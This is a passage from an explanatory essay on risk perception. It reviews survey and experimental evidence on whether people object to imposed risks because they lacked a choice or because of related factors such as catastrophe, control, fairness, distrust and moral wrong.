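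The simple correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk had not grown either. It is almost exactly zero when calculated from the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber list for the 30 activities. People saw nuclear power as involuntary and very risky, but they also saw smoking and motorcycles as very risky, even though they considered them voluntary. They saw vaccinations and X-rays as fairly involuntary but hardly risky.

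### Skiing against nuclear power

Participants in 2013 rated skiing the most voluntary risk and nuclear power the least, so comparing the two tests Starr's claim. They thought nuclear power was about 2.8 times as beneficial as skiing, which under Starr's cube rule would raise its acceptable risk about 21-fold. But Starr also claimed that people accept 1,000 times more risk when it is voluntary, so the acceptable risk from skiing should still be almost 50 times higher than that from nuclear power. Participants instead judged a higher risk acceptable for nuclear power than for skiing.

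| | Involuntariness (1 to 7) | Benefit | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be | Acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.57 | 21 | 29 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |

These acceptable levels come from the risk group. The benefit group's levels were 4.0 for skiing and 24.1 for nuclear power. So the acceptable level for nuclear power was about six times that for skiing in the benefit group and about eleven times in the risk group.

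This result is weaker evidence against Starr than it seems. He measured deaths per hour of exposure, whereas the participants judged the total risk from each activity, and many more people live with electricity from reactors than ski. The division also favours activities that people already consider very risky. If two activities should both be three times safer, the one with the higher risk score automatically gets the higher acceptable level.

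The figure for skiing is also odd. It is hard to believe that people wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but were content with smoking, which the same group gave a factor of 1.0. The researchers used geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme answers, but a few people can still change them a lot. If half the group had been happy with skiing as it was, the other half would have had to ask for it to be about 146 times safer, on average, to produce a figure of 12.1.

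A broader comparison shows a smaller difference. In the risk group, the average acceptable level was 29.5 for the five most voluntary activities (skiing, alcohol, mountain climbing, swimming and smoking) and 25.8 for the five least voluntary (nuclear power, pesticides, electric power, food preservatives and surgery). The voluntary five averaged only about a third as much benefit, so a defender of Starr could say that people accepted slightly more risk from them for much less benefit.

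That defence is weak because benefit no longer seemed to affect how much risk people would accept. The correlation between the two was slightly negative in both groups and could easily have been due to chance. Comparing two items with the same benefit score also gives Starr little support. Food preservatives and general aviation, which covers private flying, both scored 41 for benefit, and people considered preservatives clearly less voluntary. In the risk group, the acceptable levels were 15.1 for preservatives and 14.5 for flying, a very slight difference in the opposite direction to Starr's prediction. In the benefit group they were 12.2 and 16.4, which fits his prediction, but neither difference was near a factor of 1,000.

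### Separating choice from the other eight scales

Fox-Glassman and Weber did find an effect of choice on perceived risk when they used regression to estimate how perceived risk changed with voluntariness while the other eight scales stayed constant. Each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale added 10.2 points of perceived risk. In a separate regression, each step added 15.6 points of perceived benefit. They attribute the benefit result to societies being more likely to impose a risky technology on everyone when it is very useful. Electric power, for example, scored high on both involuntariness and benefit.

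An effect of 10 points per step is large, given that the average risk score was 35. But the same regression found that each step towards greater controllability added 14.7 points of perceived risk, which is very odd. Taken literally, this result would mean that people are more afraid of dangers they can avoid by their own skill.

Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that people knowingly take on many of the activities with high risk scores, such as smoking, police work and driving. That may be part of the answer. The regression may also have been unable to separate the scales properly. Breaking down its prediction for skiing and nuclear power shows how the separate effects offset one another.

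| Scale | Skiing | Nuclear power | Points added to nuclear power's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 1.57 | 5.08 | +35.8 |
| Controllable | 5.08 | 2.19 | −42.5 |
| Old rather than new | 6.10 | 3.73 | +34.1 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 1.90 | 3.59 | −29.2 |
| The other five scales together | | | +34.8 |
| Total | | | +33.0 |

The actual gap in perceived risk was 35 points, so the regression's total is very close. Its estimates of the separate effects are much less trustworthy. According to the regression, lack of choice makes nuclear power 36 points scarier than skiing, and lack of control makes it 42 points less scary. These two scales had a correlation of −0.80, which means that the activities people choose are mostly the ones they can control. The separate estimates therefore depend on the few exceptions, such as commercial aviation, which passengers choose but can't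 control. One or two different exceptions might have changed the estimates considerably.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, got a different answer from a larger set of hazards. They reanalyzed ratings that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff collected in 1978 and 1979 from 175 people, who rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. The reanalysis used 84 of those hazards. When involuntariness was considered alone, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) went with a rise of 0.39 standard deviations in dread. For perceived risk the figure was 0.20, which was only weak evidence of a link.

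Gregory and Mendelsohn then added expected deaths, benefits and five other characteristics, including fairness, catastrophic potential and harm to future generations. Both figures fell almost to zero. They had left out the control scale, so control can't explain the drop. One possibility they mention is that choice stands in for something else, such as fairness or personal benefit. So choice had a large effect on perceived risk in one regression but none in another.

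More participants would not settle the disagreement. Both regressions used one average per hazard, so Fox-Glassman and Weber had 30 data points for nine scales. Recruiting 7,500 people instead of 75 would make each average more precise, but there would still be only 30 averages, with the same overlaps among the scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber also warn that neither their study nor the original was large enough for a proper statistical comparison of the two sets of factors.

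The averages also hide differences between people. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that grouped people by how they judged risks and benefits. One group thought some activities were both risky and highly beneficial, while another thought that anything beneficial must be low in risk, so the average may not resemble anyone in either group.

The voluntariness scale was also fairly crude. Participants rated whether people take on each risk voluntarily, but they weren't asked separately whether people could get out of it or had any say in the collective decision. Even nuclear power, rated the most involuntary item in 2013, scored only 5.08 out of 7. No hazard on the list was as inescapable as human extinction, so applying the participants' answers to extinction means extrapolating well beyond what they rated.

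## Do people object to the lack of choice itself, or to what usually comes with it?

A family living beside a reactor may object to it simply because nobody asked them. They may also fear a meltdown, have no way to prevent one, resent that the electricity goes to a city 50 miles away, or distrust the utility. Imposed hazards tend to provoke all of these complaints at once. The lack of choice may therefore be why people reject such hazards, or it may only accompany the real reason, a problem statisticians call confounding.

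Compulsory vaccination is one example. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list of factors that Slovic reviewed, gives three reasons why vaccines can raise fear: people make them, any harm falls on children, and state laws impose the risk. A parent who objects might be reacting to any of the three, and may not know which.

Fine-particle air pollution, which is on the same list, comes closer to separating the two. Hardly anyone can avoid breathing it, yet people fear it much less than scientists think they should, because it is chronic and awareness of it is low. This suggests that a lack of choice isn't enough to alarm people, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because people can't resent an exposure they haven't heard of.

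*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes an example of this. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on ethylene dibromide, a fumigant used on soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater, which the public was already worried about. From the start, people heard about cancer risks from the chemical in food and water but not in the air, even though those who inhaled it had no more choice than those who ate it.

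Because of confounding, involuntariness can correlate with demands for regulation even when choice has no effect on them. Suppose, for illustration, that these demands depend only on how catastrophic a hazard is, with a correlation of 0.7, and that involuntary hazards tend to be the catastrophic ones, with a correlation of 0.6. Involuntariness and demands for regulation will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. A researcher who never asked about catastrophe would probably conclude that people object to the lack of choice itself.

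### Catastrophe

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suspected that Starr had made roughly this mistake. In a 1980 book chapter, they suggested that voluntariness might be irrelevant to how much risk people accept. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), an anonymous summary of the chapter, they had not set out to test Starr's claim, but their survey let them do so. Acceptable risk was more closely related to an activity's benefits than to whether people chose it. They thought people might demand strict standards for involuntary hazards because those hazards tended to be the ones that could kill many people at once.

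Ratings collected by Slovic and colleagues give some support to the idea that people object to what usually comes with a lack of choice, rather than to the lack of choice itself. In the pooled answers of 95 laypeople about 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated 0.30 with catastrophic potential and only 0.05 with involuntariness. But 0.30 is not very high either, and these figures don't cover acceptable risk.

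A more awkward result came from a small study in which 21 women rated the seriousness of ten imaginary accidents. In one, a meteorite hit a stadium and killed 4,000 people. In another, a reactor core partly melted, and one person died. The researchers had designed half of the accidents to suggest that something was wrong with a whole technology. For example, if the steering fails in a new model of car, every car of that model may have the same fault, whereas people learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice.

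The number of deaths was closely related to how much suffering the women thought an accident would cause. It was unrelated to how worried they would be or how much effort they thought should go into preventing another one. Those answers depended more on whether the accident revealed something new about the danger.

Judged by deaths alone, the stadium should have worried people far more than the reactor. But a theory based on catastrophic potential can still explain this result, because a small reactor accident may frighten people by suggesting that a large one is possible. In a follow-up study, 78 students rated how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning about each of 30 hazards. Their ratings correlated 0.58 with the dread factor and 0.71 with the unknown factor. People therefore seem to worry about disasters that they can imagine and that nobody appears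 to understand well enough to prevent.

### Lack of control

Skiers and drivers choose their risks, but they also have some control over them. Someone who believes that skill prevents accidents can accept a high accident rate, because the accidents seem likely to happen to other people. The psychologist Ola Svenson reported in 1981 that a large majority of the American drivers he questioned considered themselves safer than the median driver, which at most half of them could be. On this explanation, people tolerate voluntary risks because they underestimate their own share of the danger. Asking for their consent would make little difference to them if they then had no control over the risk.

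The survey data do little to support this. In the ratings of the 95 laypeople, the correlation between controllability and perceived risk had a magnitude of only 0.07, about as weak as the correlation between choice and perceived risk. But the ratings may be a poor test, because participants judged the risk of death to everyone affected, and perceived control mainly changes what people expect to happen to themselves. For example, a motorcyclist can, without contradiction, rate motorcycles among the most dangerous things on the list and expect to be safe on his own.

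Control also differs from having a say. Voting on a reactor doesn't give residents the power to stop a meltdown. If people mind losing personal control, a referendum would do almost nothing to address their complaint. They may instead care about who has control. Gregory and Mendelsohn speculate that people are wary of technologies controlled by third parties such as corporations, but they had no data to test this. They had deliberately limited their study to features of a hazard that a risk manager could change, which ruled out the control scale.

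### Unfair sharing of risks and benefits

People who can refuse a risk usually accept it only if they get something in return. Voluntary risks therefore tend to come with benefits for the person who bears them, while imposed risks often don't. This may make fairness the hardest of the five explanations to separate from choice.

Gregory and Mendelsohn's regressions are the best attempt to use the original ratings to separate the effect of choice from the effects of what usually comes with it. Choice lost almost all of its effect once they included other characteristics. To show what took its place, the table gives the effect of each characteristic, again in standard deviations, with the others in the regression held constant. The last two columns come from a check in which Gregory and Mendelsohn reduced every seven-point scale to low, middle or high and grouped the death estimates in a similar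 way.

| Characteristic | Dread | Perceived risk | Dread, coarser scales | Perceived risk, coarser scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Kills many at once | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Risks and benefits fall on different people | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Threatens future generations | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gives personal pleasure | −0.37 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.17 |
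| Expected deaths in an average year | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The coefficient for choice is close to zero in every column. Personal pleasure lowers both dread and perceived risk in every version, so people may seem to tolerate chosen risks partly because they choose things they enjoy. The threat to future generations has the largest coefficients on the full scales. This threat is arguably also a matter of fairness, since people not yet born bear the risk and had no part in the decision.

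The direct measure of fairness predicts perceived risk less well. Its coefficients on the full scales could easily be due to chance, and are statistically reliable only on the coarser scales. Catastrophe does even worse, because on the full scales catastrophic hazards appear slightly less risky than others, other things being equal. Gregory and Mendelsohn think this may be because smoking and drinking, which people considered very risky, mainly kill the people who do them, one at a time. The regression may also be unable to separate catastrophe from the threat to future generations, since hazards rated high on one tend to be rated high on the other. If so, the coefficient for future generations may include some of catastrophe's real effect.

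People may also not think much about future generations unless a researcher brings them up. Slovic and colleagues report that when Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial facilities, nobody expressed concern for future generations. A scale can have a large coefficient because people use it to express a general dislike of a technology, even if the concern it measures was not one of their reasons.

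A bigger problem for the fairness explanation is that offering people compensation for a risk can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby, and just over half said yes. When they added that the government would compensate every resident, support fell to about a quarter. If the residents' only objection had been that they would bear the risk while others got the benefit, the money should have helped. The economists concluded that the offer had undermined people's sense of civic duty.

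Lack of choice could also influence people's reactions even if its coefficient is zero. Suppose that imposing a risk on people makes them see it as unfair, and that the unfairness makes them dread it. Lack of choice would then be a cause of the dread, but a regression that holds fairness constant would not show this, just as a study of whether rain causes accidents would find nothing if it compared only equally wet roads. The regressions show only that choice adds little beyond the other characteristics they include. Telling people that a risk was imposed on them might still change their reaction by making them notice the unfairness.

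### Distrust, blame and Sandman's "outrage"

People may react mainly to the person or company that imposes a risk. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, report that distrust of the people and institutions that manage risks is strongly linked to seeing those risks as unacceptably high and to political activism against them. Kasperson and colleagues similarly argue that the wider damage from an accident often depends less on deaths and injuries than on whether there is someone to blame, whether the institutions in charge seem adequate, and whether the process seems fair.

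In the 1980s, Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, proposed the formula "risk equals hazard plus outrage". He used "hazard" for roughly what an engineer would calculate and "outrage" for everything else that upsets people. One of his favourite examples compared two groups of homeowners in New Jersey. In one area, radon seeped into houses from natural rock, and most people did little about it. In several suburbs to the east, radon came from soil that a radium factory had contaminated decades earlier, and residents organized and demanded that the government remove it. Both groups were exposed to the same gas without choosing it, but only the second had someone to blame.

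The two groups differed in control as well as blame. A homeowner with natural radon could fix the problem with better ventilation, and nobody else was going to do it. Residents with contaminated soil needed the state to act and had to depend on officials they might not trust. So even this comparison, which holds choice roughly constant, doesn't separate the effect of blame from the effect of control.

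Sandman and three colleagues later tested the effect of outrage more directly, in experiments published in 1993. They gave people invented newspaper stories about a chemical spill. Some stories described evasive officials and angry residents, while others described open officials and calm residents. Readers of the first kind of story saw more risk in the spill, even when the technical facts were the same. Distrust may explain part of this difference, but the residents' anger is also a kind of evidence, because readers may reasonably suspect that the residents know something the article left out.

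Another weakness of outrage as an explanation is that it covers most of the competing explanations. Sandman's list of what produces it includes coercion, unfairness, lack of control, dread, moral wrong and untrustworthy officials, so finding that outrage matters doesn't tell us which of them is responsible. The list is still useful to a company that wants to know why people are angry with it.

Rejecting a technology may also lead to distrust, since people who dislike it have good reason to distrust whoever is selling it. In a 2005 study of genetically modified food in Britain, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that trust in regulators looked more like an expression of people's general attitude to the food than a cause of it.

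Distrust and lack of choice are hard to separate outside a survey, as attempts to site hazardous waste facilities show. Kunreuther and Slovic report that during the 1980s, California companies and agencies cancelled or postponed 28 of 34 proposed waste incinerators. Some state governments tried to get around local opposition by taking the decision away from local governments. This often backfired, because opponents could still go to court, and the dispute could become prominent enough to threaten politicians' re-election.

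A national workshop then drew up guidelines based on informed consent. Residents of a possible host community would investigate the facility and negotiate the terms, and any community could refuse. Kunreuther and Slovic say there is evidence that these principles made several siting efforts more successful. But the guidelines also provided for regular inspections and for fines if the operator broke safety standards, and the communities that agreed were presumably the ones that minded the facility least. The successes could therefore be due to the right to refuse or to whatever came with it.

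### A sense of moral wrong

Someone can object to an imposed risk without fearing it. A patient may be furious to learn that a surgeon performed an unauthorized but harmless procedure on her, although she was never in much danger. The surgeon wronged her by acting without her permission. If people see imposed technological risks the same way, their objection need not depend much on the chance of harm.

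The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca gave this kind of objection a name in their 1997 article *Protected Values*. A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of other goods. Baron and Spranca asked people about acts such as wiping out a species by clearing natural forest, and whether any benefit could be great enough to justify them. People who said no also tended to say that the amount of damage didn't matter, so that destroying one species was as wrong as destroying many.

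Ignoring the amount seems irrational to anyone who judges acts by their results, but it makes sense if the value works as a rule about conduct. A witness breaks the rule against perjury whether they lie under oath once or five times. If no benefit could justify breaking a rule, there is little point in working out how much harm each breach would do. Even discussing the amount can feel like starting to negotiate. The Swiss residents who turned against the repository when the government offered money may have similarly felt as though someone were trying to bribe them.

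If someone believes no company may risk strangers' lives, learning that the chance of disaster is 1% and not 10% might be irrelevant to them, and would give them no reason to drop their objection. Someone who judges by results would think the same news removed nine-tenths of the problem. Yet both people might give the same answer when asked to rate how voluntary the risk is on a seven-point scale.

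Probably few people hold such values as strictly as they say. Every car journey imposes a tiny risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, yet almost nobody thinks this makes driving wrong. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who called a value absolute often made exceptions when asked about specific cases, especially if the harm was very small or very unlikely. Many protected values may thus be strong opinions that people state as absolute rules until someone gives them a counterexample. If so, the size of a risk matters once it is small enough. A person might object as much to a 1% risk as to a 10% risk, but would accept a risk of one in a billion.

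Slovic's original scales did not measure whether people thought a hazard was morally wrong. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg considered this a serious omission. In studies around 2000, he asked people whether a technology was immoral or tampered with nature, and found that their answers considerably improved predictions of perceived risk. More recently, Bassarak, Pfister and Böhm (2017) added morality ratings to the usual scales and found that these were closely related to dread. People tended to think a risk was more immoral if they dreaded it more.

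Moral condemnation may make people dread a hazard, or people may condemn whatever frightens them. Adding a moral scale to the questionnaire can make the predictions more accurate without showing which comes first.

### Averages across hazards and differences between people

Nearly all of these correlations compare hazards, showing whether those that people on average call involuntary are also those they consider risky on average. But a campaigner or a regulator usually wants to know whether a particular person who sees a hazard as imposed will worry about it more than a neighbour who doesn't. The answers to these two questions can differ. For example, countries with more doctors per head tend to have healthier people, but within any one country, the people who see doctors most often tend to be less healthy.

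Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, challenged what they saw as the early studies' assumption that characteristics such as dread and involuntariness belong to the hazards themselves. If that were true, everyone would rate a reactor similarly, and averaging their ratings would lose little information. They tested this by comparing analyses of average ratings with analyses of individuals' ratings.

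Slovic and colleagues had made a similar comparison in the early 1980s, using the 95 laypeople. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether people who rated it higher on a characteristic also thought it was riskier. The table compares the results, with signs set so that a positive number means more of the characteristic goes with more perceived risk.

| Rating | Across the 30 hazards | Between people, average of the 30 hazards | Between people, nuclear power | Between people, bicycles |
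|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Kills many at once | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Dreaded | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Should be made safer | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Dread accounts for about 46% of the variation in average perceived risk across hazards (0.68 squared), but only about 6% of the differences between people in how risky they think nuclear power is. Using the first figure to predict differences between individuals would greatly overestimate the role of dread.

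Choice shows a slightly opposite pattern. It hardly matters when comparing hazards, but people who considered nuclear power more involuntary than others did also tended to think it was riskier, and for pesticides the correlation reached 0.32. With 95 people, a correlation of 0.20 is barely distinguishable from chance, and the pesticide result was the highest of 30. Still, this is one of the few places in the early data where people who see a risk as more imposed also see it as larger. The correlations don't show which view causes the other, since someone who already hates pesticides may be inclined to agree with anything bad said about them.

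In the most persistent criticism of the method, Sjöberg argued that the psychometric model seems to explain a lot mainly because researchers average people's answers, which hides their disagreements, and that it explains only around a fifth of the variation in individuals' answers. He also thought that part of this remaining explanation was close to circular. People who say they dread a hazard are partly saying that they think it is very risky, so dread may be a result of perceived risk or another name for it. If he is right, we learn little from the finding that dread predicts perceived risk better than choice does.

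Gregory and Mendelsohn's results partly counter the charge of circularity. If dread were just another name for perceived risk, the same characteristics should predict both. But on the full scales, expected deaths had a clear effect on perceived risk and almost none on dread. People seem to recognize that they don't dread some very deadly activities, such as driving. The difference shrinks on the coarser scales, where expected deaths also predict dread, so dread and perceived risk are probably distinct, but less so than the full-scale results suggest.

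Correlations between individuals can also be low when a real relationship exists. Some people use the extreme ends of a scale while others stay near the middle, and anyone giving hundreds of ratings will make some careless mistakes. Averaging across people removes most of this noise. If two characteristics were perfectly correlated but nine-tenths of the variation in each single rating were random error, the correlation would be 0.1 between single ratings but about 0.91 between averages of 95 people. Agreement can also hide a relationship. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it is riskier than others do, even if it is the reason they all consider it risky.

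For that reason, Gardner and colleagues looked for disagreement. They questioned 367 people about nuclear power, including members of an environmental group, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. According to Slovic and colleagues, the study found many of the same relationships when comparing people that earlier studies had found when comparing hazards.

Most critics' comparisons were also confounded, because researchers who stopped averaging answers usually also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) separated the two changes in a study in Santiago, Chile, reported in *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*. Using individual answers instead of averages reduced how much the model explained about both riskiness and acceptability, and comparing people instead of hazards reduced it by a similar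 amount. Sjöberg was therefore right that averages make the model look stronger than it is for individuals. But part of the drop he complained of comes from using the model to explain why people disagree, when its designers wanted to explain why reactors frighten people more than bicycles do.

As a compromise, Bronfman and colleagues also derived a single set of factors from everyone's average ratings, then related each person's risk judgments to those factors separately. Dread could then be closely related to one respondent's judgments but hardly related to another's. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999), in *Simultaneous analysis of individual and aggregate responses in psychometric data*, used a multilevel model for a similar purpose. Such a model estimates the differences between hazards and between people together, so the researcher doesn't have to average over either.

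If people weigh the characteristics so differently, it may be a mistake to look for a single one that explains aversion to imposed risk. Kunreuther and Slovic compare risks to games. Most games have some of the usual features, such as opponents, time limits or a way to win, but no feature is essential to all of them. Likewise, voluntariness might be central to a dispute about compulsory vaccination and barely matter in one about floods. This is plausible, but a theory that lets any characteristic matter in any dispute is very hard to prove wrong.

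Slovic and colleagues suggested a more practical solution, which was to use invented hazards instead of real ones. A researcher can describe each hazard by its characteristics alone and combine these so that no two are correlated. Five characteristics that are each either high or low give 32 combinations, and half of the catastrophic hazards will be voluntary. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that some of these combinations may not exist and are therefore hard to judge. For example, it isn't easy to say how much you would fear a catastrophe that strikes thousands of people at once if all of them had freely chosen the risk and could have avoided it by being careful.

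## What happens when researchers change only whether people had a choice?

The cleanest test would be to let one group choose a danger, give another group the same danger without asking them, and compare their reactions. Researchers have rarely done this with anything frightening, because no ethics committee would let them expose people to a serious hazard against their will. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small gambles, imagined dangers, and surveys about which deaths to prevent. Governments have also occasionally given people a choice or a say they had lacked, and the change in opinion afterwards is a rough substitute for an experiment.

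### Choosing a lottery ticket

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described a lottery she had run among office workers, with tickets at a dollar each. Some workers picked their own ticket, while the seller assigned tickets to the others. Langer later asked the workers how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so choosing apparently made people value the same gamble more than four times as highly.

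That is a large effect for such a trivial choice, and there are reasons to doubt it. The tickets carried pictures of football players, so people who chose may just have wanted to keep a favourite. Anton Kühberger and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 1990s but could not reliably reproduce the gap. A lottery also offers a prize, and feeling lucky about a ticket is very different from feeling safe near a reactor.

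In their 2007 studies of risk perception, Loran Nordgren, Joop van der Pligt and Frenk van Harreveld separated choosing a risk from being able to control its outcome. Control made a risk seem smaller, as most researchers would expect, but choice made it seem larger. They traced the effect of choice to regret, because people expected to feel worse about a bad outcome if they had chosen the risk themselves.

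This result is consistent with Starr's claim, which was about acceptable risk. A skier may think a slope is more dangerous because she would have only herself to blame, and still not want anyone to close it. But the result counts against the assumption that telling people they had no choice will make a danger seem bigger. If the regret explanation is right, telling them this could make the danger seem slightly smaller.

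Control also has a clearer role than choice in an early German project that combined surveys with two laboratory experiments, one using medical capsules and the other "poisoned water". In *Man, Technology and Risk*, Renn summed up the whole project by naming five main influences on how people evaluate risks. The list includes whether people can personally influence the risk but not whether they chose it, although personal influence may partly cover choice.

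The effect of choice may also depend on the hazard. In *Risk Perception*, Renn (1985) compared survey answers about nine sources of risk. Voluntariness was associated with a more favourable view of electrical appliances, but the possibility of catastrophe was the dominant factor in views of nuclear power. These correlations don't establish cause, but they suggest that even a well-designed experiment on one hazard may reveal little about another.

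### Which deaths would people rather prevent?

Economists have approached the question by asking people to weigh preventing deaths from imposed risks against preventing deaths from chosen ones. Someone who thinks preventing one death from an imposed risk is as good as preventing two from a chosen risk has a premium of 2 for imposed risk. If Starr's figure carried over to this kind of choice, it would imply a premium of about 1,000.

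Subramanian and Cropper (2000), in *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, reported a telephone survey of 1,013 American adults from late 1993. Interviewers described a public health programme and an environmental one, such as teaching children about smoking and controlling industrial air pollution, and asked which would be better for society if both cost the same and saved the same number of lives. They then said the rejected programme would save several times as many lives, and asked whether the person would switch. Most people did this for two of the six pairs of programmes.

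Respondents also rated each risk from 1 to 10 on several scales. The voluntariness scale measured how much they blamed the people exposed to the risk. On average, they blamed people who might die in car crashes 1.92 times as much as people who breathed exhaust fumes.

But blame had no reliable effect on which programme they chose. In Subramanian and Cropper's model, the value of a programme is the number of lives it saves multiplied by each of its ratings, with each rating raised to some power. For blame, the estimated power is −0.047. If people gave one risk the lowest possible blame rating and another the highest, the programme against the second would need to save only about 11% more lives to be equally attractive. Allowing for sampling error could raise that to about 50%, which is still far below Starr's factor.

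Control mattered more than blame. The same calculation gives a difference of about 89% between risks at opposite ends of the scale for how easily people can avoid them. Dropping control from the model did not make blame important, so overlap between the two scales probably doesn't explain the weak result for blame. Respondents cared most about how serious a risk was and whether the programme would work.

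The table gives the results for each pair. The third column is the model's estimate of how many lives the health programme would have to save for the median respondent to find the two programmes equally good.

| Health programme and environmental programme | Chose the environmental one when both saved the same number | Lives the health programme must save for every 100 saved by the other | Kept the environmental one at the most extreme ratio |
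|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking education; industrial air pollution control | 55% | 159 | 21% (100 to 1) |
| Colon cancer screening; cleaner drinking water | 54% | 107 | 27% (100 to 1) |
| Passenger airbags; car emission controls | 54% | 83 | 30% (100 to 1) |
| Pneumonia vaccine; industrial air pollution control | 63% | 162 | 15% (300 to 1) |
| Radon control in homes; workplace smoking ban | 65% | 206 | 13% (100 to 1) |
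| Radon control in homes; ban on pesticides on fruit | 72% | 213 | 16% (500 to 1) |

The largest premium is only about 2, and lack of choice can't easily explain it. The environmental programme had its biggest advantage in the two radon pairs. Respondents thought people exposed to radon were less to blame than people exposed to tobacco smoke at work or to pesticides, so an aversion to imposed risk should have pushed them towards radon control.

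These exchange rates are less precise than they look. A majority preferred emission controls to airbags when both saved the same number of lives, yet under the model, emission controls would have to save 20% more lives to be equally preferred. Respondents also seemed to notice which programme saved more lives but paid little attention to how many more. If people answering a telephone survey respond to 5 to 1 and 50 to 1 in much the same way, no model can recover a precise ratio from their answers.

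The last column is harder to reconcile with a small premium. In the first three pairs, between a fifth and a third of respondents stayed with clean air or water even when the alternative would save 100 times as many lives. Taken literally, their answers mean they would do so however many more lives the alternative saved. They resemble the people with protected values described by Baron and Spranca, so a minority may have a premium far above 1,000 even though the median is 2.

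Consent is only one possible reason for their refusal. About 60% of those who chose industrial pollution control over smoking education said they had also thought of benefits besides saving lives, such as less acid rain. About 13% also refused to switch from smoking education when pollution control would save 50 times as many lives, which is hard to see as a protest against imposed risk.

Blame is also an imperfect measure of choice. Respondents were asked how much young people were to blame for smoking, and someone might think a 14-year-old chose to smoke but is too young to blame. Respondents were also choosing for a state other than their own, so they were judging risks to strangers. People may object much more strongly when someone else makes the decision for them.

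### The London Underground premium, and how it shrank

In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people. London Underground later paid for research into whether it should spend more than road planners do to prevent each death. Underground passengers don't control the train, and they depend on a company for their safety. If lack of control or choice matters, preventing a death on the Underground should be worth more than preventing one on the road.

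The main study took place in early 1994, with 30 discussion groups of people who used both the Underground and cars. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the crucial question, in which researchers asked people whether they would rather prevent 25 to 30 deaths in small Underground accidents or the same number in small road accidents, at the same cost. Of the 218 people who answered, 41% preferred the Underground scheme, 15% preferred the road scheme, and 44% thought them equally good. Those with a preference then said how many deaths the road scheme would have to prevent for the two schemes to be equally good.

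On average, participants valued preventing an Underground death 1.51 times as highly as preventing a road death. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, attributed this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility. They found no sign that it came from fear of large accidents, and 67% of participants rejected the statement that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. This is also evidence against the theory that people object to imposed risks mainly because those risks tend to be catastrophic.

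The researchers later decided that they had been averaging the answers badly. Suppose one person values preventing an Underground death twice as highly as preventing a road death, and another values preventing a road death twice as highly as preventing an Underground death. Their views should cancel out, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so the pair appear to favour the Underground. If you calculate the ratio the other way round, the average is still 1.25, but now the same two people appear to favour the roads.

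The new method avoids this by giving each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option the appropriate fraction, then averaging the scores for each option. In the example, both options average 0.75, so the ratio is 1. For the Underground answers, the new method reduces the premium from 1.51 to 1.16, which Jones-Lee and Spackman regard as effectively no difference. The premium may therefore not exist, in which case there is little point in debating whether choice or control explains it.

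Studies of main-line railways gave similar results. In 1998 Chilton and colleagues asked 130 people in England and Wales to compare rail deaths with road deaths, and found that they valued preventing a rail death slightly less than preventing a road death, at a ratio of 0.83. The following year two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. A follow-up study of 150 people in the London commuter area found a ratio of 1.003 overall and 1.157 among those who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train.

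So even a notorious crash, which made the dangers of rail travel vivid to commuters, only raised the priority people gave to rail safety to about that of road safety. Participants dreaded train accidents more than car accidents, but Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest that this made little difference because people knew trains were much safer than cars and saw less need to make them safer still. If they are right, an aversion to uncontrolled risk might have affected these answers but been offset by the belief that trains were already safe.

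All of these transport studies are weak tests of choice, because a passenger chooses to take the Underground about as freely as a driver chooses to drive. They differ mostly in how much control they have. The ratios would be more informative if the researchers had compared passengers with people who live beside the line and never board a train.

### Deaths that people bring on themselves

The largest premium in the British research appears when the victims have behaved badly. More than three-quarters of deaths on British railways involved people acting irresponsibly or illegally, including trespassers and people who took their own lives. In 2006 researchers therefore questioned 1,033 people at home and 1,957 online about programmes that would each prevent ten deaths, but from different causes. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010)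 reports that people put a premium on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system over deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsibility.

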